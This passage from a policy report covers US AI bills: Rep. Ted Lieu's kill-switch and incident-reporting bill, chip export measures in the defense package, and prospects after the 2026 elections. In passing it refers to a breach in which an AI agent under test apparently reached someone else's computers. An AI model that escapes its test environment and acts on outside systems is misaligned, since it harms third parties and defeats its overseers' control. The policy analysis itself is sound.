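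The bill would require certain companies to maintain a way to shut down their AI systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

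The bill sets two financial tests for coverage. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices, and a company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would not cover the unreleased virology model in the previous section's example, because its developer has earned nothing from it.

The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It requires reports only of incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The sponsors probably wanted to spare companies from reporting every alarming test result, but the exemption for testing should end when an agent reaches someone else's computers.

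A kill switch also does nothing about theft, since a developer can't shut down a copy running on a thief's machines. The breach gave Congress a concrete reason to act on autonomous agents, and new proposals addressed that problem. No publicly known theft of model weights has given Congress a similar reason to impose security duties. This may be partly why those duties have remained a minor part of broader bills, though the link is hard to prove.

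### The lame-duck session

Lieu said in November that Congress could pass his bill before it adjourned. In early December, his bill and the FRONTIER Act were both still in committee, and the AI measures closest to passage were about chips.

Lawmakers' anger had grown over how the administration policed chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records released on 19 November showed approval for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers as of May, none of which had shipped by then. By 3 December House and Senate leaders and the relevant chairs had agreed to put three bills into the defense package:

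- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of the equipment that makes chips.

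These bills could make stolen weights somewhat less useful to a Chinese thief, who would need powerful hardware to run them, though far less than it takes to train a model. They would not make the weights harder to steal, and they would not hinder a thief who already has American chips or works for another government.

The defense bill itself faced disagreements over total defense spending and military action against Iran, with very little time to settle them, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, and Eastland reports that the final text of this one could appear within days. The White House, which lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, could still lobby for changes.

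### Prospects in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, counting independents who sit with them. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The results don't show that those voters wanted rules on weapons capability or the security of model weights, and many may have been thinking about electricity bills and jobs.

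The change will put supporters of frontier-model rules in stronger positions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Jack Reed, a sponsor of S. 5616, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. That committee writes the Senate's defense bill. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on AI testing, audits and disclosure. More than two dozen House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

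A binding security requirement will compete with many other AI proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals on data centres, workers and civil rights as well as frontier safety. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. Disputes over committee jurisdiction could slow all of these proposals. Some incoming chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to keep the subject in their own committees.

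A stand-alone bill would also need Republican votes. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, at least four more than the Democrats will have. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House, up to 31 of them from Republicans, and 67 in the Senate, up to 11 of them from Republicans. Sponsors are more likely to look for terms he would sign, or to put a security duty into the next defense bill. State governments may add to the pressure for a deal. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and each new state law gives companies another reason to want a federal law.
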